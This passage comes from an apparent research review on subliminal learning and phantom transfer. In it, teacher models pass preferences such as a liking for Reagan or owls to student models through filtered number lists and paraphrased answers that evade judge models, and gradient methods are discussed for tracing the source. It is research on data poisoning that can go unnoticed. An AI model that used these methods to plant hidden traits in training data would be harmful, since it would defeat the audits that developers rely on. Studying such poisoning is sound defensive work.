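| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column leaves out the less successful students, so it overstates the typical effect between different models. In Pythia, the strongest of these effects often required training the student for so long that it got worse at predicting text.

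Small changes in training can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves. Qwen then named wolves in up to 50% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only about 13% with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of small added components (LoRA), so they call it an artefact. That conclusion is too strong, because Tang and colleagues observed the effect in a small Pythia model when training all its parameters.

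### Phantom transfer

Numbers are unusual training data, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed a similar effect with short answers to everyday instructions. The teacher models favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and filters removed answers that referred to the target or showed any detectable fondness for it. The preference still passed to students from other model families. For example, after training on a Gemma 3 teacher's answers, Qwen3 14B named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers, while a control student never did.

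The researchers then tried to remove whatever carried the preference. In one test, a judge model that knew the target and how the researchers had made the data deleted every suspicious answer. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. Averaged over two GPT-4.1 students and the four targets, the published figures give these rates of naming the target:

| Change to the training data | Answers naming the target |
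|---|---|
| A random tenth removed | 58% |
| Answers flagged by the informed judge removed | 51% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 36% |

The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the answers for any target. Its failure shows that those answers were not necessary, but the biased teacher also wrote all the remaining ones. Paraphrasing is a better test because it changes the whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from both methods as marginal, but that is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for Reagan, which fell from 78% to 24% after paraphrasing. The preference still survived in most cases, so exact wording cannot be its only source.

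Openly expressing a preference may not be enough to transmit it either. When the researchers produced a preference by adding a direction to a teacher's activations, the unfiltered answers often praised the target openly but usually influenced students less than the filtered answers did. The teacher was a smaller model, though, so the comparison is loose.

### Subtle meaning or patterns private to a model

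One explanation is that the data contain meaning too faint for the filters to catch. A model that favours Britain may choose British words and a warm tone, and any model that learned these associations from human text could pick up the preference. Two of the answers that the informed judge removed fit this explanation well. One was a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", and the other was a condolence that began "Oh, love". An expert reader might notice such cues. Draganov and colleagues suggest this mechanism because the preference passes between model families, survives paraphrasing and passes more strongly through answers to open-ended questions. In a follow-up post, *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, they find the explanation unsatisfying because, even when they know the target, they can't identify which part of the data carries the preference.

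The other explanation is that the patterns have no readable meaning, but result from accidental links inside one model and influence only models with similar links. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding the same random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student. If the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as linking cats to the number nine because of their "nine lives", noise should have weakened it. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. But noise might also make a model easier to change by any fine-tuning. Training the noisy models on openly stated preferences would have been a useful control.

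In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference faithfully paraphrased ordinary-language texts, and a student based on the same model trained on the paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the texts were unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. The topic and opinions of the texts evidently mattered little, though a tone could survive a faithful paraphrase.

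The links between preferences and numbers are probably not completely random. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 colour preferences and found clusters, in which a student acquired its teacher's preference along with similar ones. If a model represents similar colours in similar ways, those colours could share the same accidental links to numbers, so the clusters don't mean that a reader could identify a preference from the numbers.

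The two explanations can both be right, with private patterns dominating in number lists and subtle meaning dominating in phantom transfer. One test that would help separate them is to have experts sort whole datasets by whether a biased teacher wrote them, without knowing the possible targets. Success would show that the datasets contain cues people can read, but failure would not rule out subtle meaning, because the cues might be too faint for people to notice. Draganov and colleagues ran no formal test with human readers, and *From Data to Behavior* (2026) asserts that neither human annotators nor leading models can effectively identify such signals.

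A more decisive test would be to ask readers to name a cue, such as British vocabulary, then neutralise that cue throughout the data and retrain the model. If this removed the preference and an equally large, unrelated edit did not, the cue was probably the source. Transfer to an unrelated model is also informative, because a pattern specific to the original model should have no effect there. But transfer doesn't prove that a person could read the signal, since models trained on similar web pages may share associations with numbers that mean nothing to people.

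### Can gradients find the source?

A keyword search for "owl" finds nothing in a list of numbers, and a human reader or a judge model has little evidence of the trait to work from. Gradient methods are more likely to succeed, in principle. The theorem implies that training on the teacher's output changes the same parameters that make "owl" more probable, and influence functions are designed to detect that kind of overlap between texts that share no words.

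Tests so far offer partial support. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the untrained model's gradients over each set of number lists. When the teacher's preference came from a direction added to its activations, the average gradient correlated with that direction, clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. Activations showed no such correlation. But the method failed completely for teachers with a system prompt, and Hadley and Gultepe say they would probably have missed the signal without a list of candidate directions to compare it with. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that correcting for curvature substantially improves the direction recovered from a single training step. Influence functions use the inverse Hessian to make a similar correction.

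The most successful test uses gradients to recover an instruction. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) keep the model fixed and train an artificial prompt, made of adjustable numbers instead of words, to make the teacher's lists as probable as possible. They then ask the model to put this prompt into words and keep the sentences that best predict the data. The resulting text named the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs. When GPT-5.4-mini instead proposed prompts after seeing sample lists and the scores of earlier attempts, it never named the animal.

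Hu and colleagues could also recover the preference from data that hardly changed the student. Two Llama models, for example, barely acquired preferences under the usual training method, but acquired them when the researchers trained only the numerical representations of input tokens. The data therefore contained the preference whether or not the student learned it, so a method that detects a trait in a dataset may identify a source that made no difference to the trained model.

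These methods analyse whole datasets, and Egan and colleagues' method needs several. It fine-tunes one model on different tasks from the same teacher and looks for a parameter change common to all of them. This reveals the trait without anyone guessing it first, but doesn't identify which examples taught it. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) came closer to a source within the data. They found the tokens at which teacher and student would make different predictions, and excluding those tokens from training eliminated the effect. Finding these tokens requires access to the teacher, which someone auditing an unfamiliar dataset may not have.

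No published study appears to have ranked individual number lists with an influence function, removed the highest-scoring ones and shown that the student no longer acquires the preference. Even if the scores were accurate, removing those lists might have little effect. Most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, and the preference could persist if each contributes only a little. Removing the highest-scoring examples had little effect on most of the assistant habits that Rosser and Lee studied.

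### Text written by models and text written by people

When a model learns a trait from text that never mentions it, tracing the trait to the model that wrote the text may be more useful than tracing it to particular documents. This matters more as developers train on trillions of synthetic tokens. A chat model that tends to make its characters women might pass that tendency to a model trained on its text, even if the text has no gendered words, and counting words would not reveal it. This is a guess, and the effect would probably be weak if the two models had different starting parameters.

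The experiments give little reason to think that models learn humour or gender this way from human text. The theorem requires the teacher and student to start with the same parameters, and a human author shares no parameters with the model. Human writing can still contain cues too subtle for a filter to catch, but those would be ordinary indirect evidence that any suitably trained model could use. The main experiments also fine-tuned models that were already pre-trained. The students of teachers that favoured owls could already represent owls, and training on the numbers only made them choose owls more often.
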